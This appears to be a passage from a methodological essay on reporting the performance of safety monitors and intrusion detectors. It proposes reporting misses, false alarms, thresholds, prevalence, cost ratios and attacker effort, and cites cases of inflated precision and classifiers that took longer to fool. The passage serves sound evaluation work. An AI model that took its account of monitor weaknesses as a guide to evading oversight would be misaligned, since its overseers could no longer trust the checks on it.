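Moon and colleagues propose six reporting requirements for intrusion detectors, including exact counting of alarms and selection without test labels. Their clearest example of why counting matters is the detector ThreaTrace, which raised 994 alarms on one data set, only 7 of them on items labeled as part of the attack. Its own scoring put its precision at 94% because it counted attack items within two steps of an alarm as detected and ignored false alarms within two steps of an attack.

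For a safety monitor, a minimum report would contain:

- **Both errors.** Give the number of misses and of harmful items tested, and the number of false alarms and of harmless items tested, with confidence limits. Separate the main kinds of attack and of harmless traffic, and say what counts as one item.
- **The threshold.** State its value, the data used to choose it, and whether the reported errors come from different data.
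- **The prevalence.** Give the expected share of harmful items in real use, or a range, and the share in the test.
- **The cost range.** Say for which cost ratios the monitor is cheaper than the alternatives, including never flagging and flagging everything.
- **The attacker's effort.** Report how many people or programs attacked the monitor, for how long and how many times, and what each success required. Say whether they could see scores and whether they faced the final threshold.

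For detector A, the developer might record in such a report 30 misses in 3,000 harmful items (upper limit 1.4%) and 2,000 false alarms in 10,000 harmless ones. The developer would add that, at a prevalence of 1%, A does less total harm than B if a miss is more than 110 times as bad as a false alarm, and less than flagging everything if a miss is less than 7,920 times as bad. A reader who disagrees about the prevalence or how bad a miss is could then redo the comparison.

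Attacker effort needs its own measurement because a miss rate on a fixed test does not predict how long it takes to fool a monitor. Redwood's first and last classifiers had the same low miss rate on ordinary text, but the last took about twice as long to fool. An operator could compare such attack times with how long a real attacker would be willing to spend.
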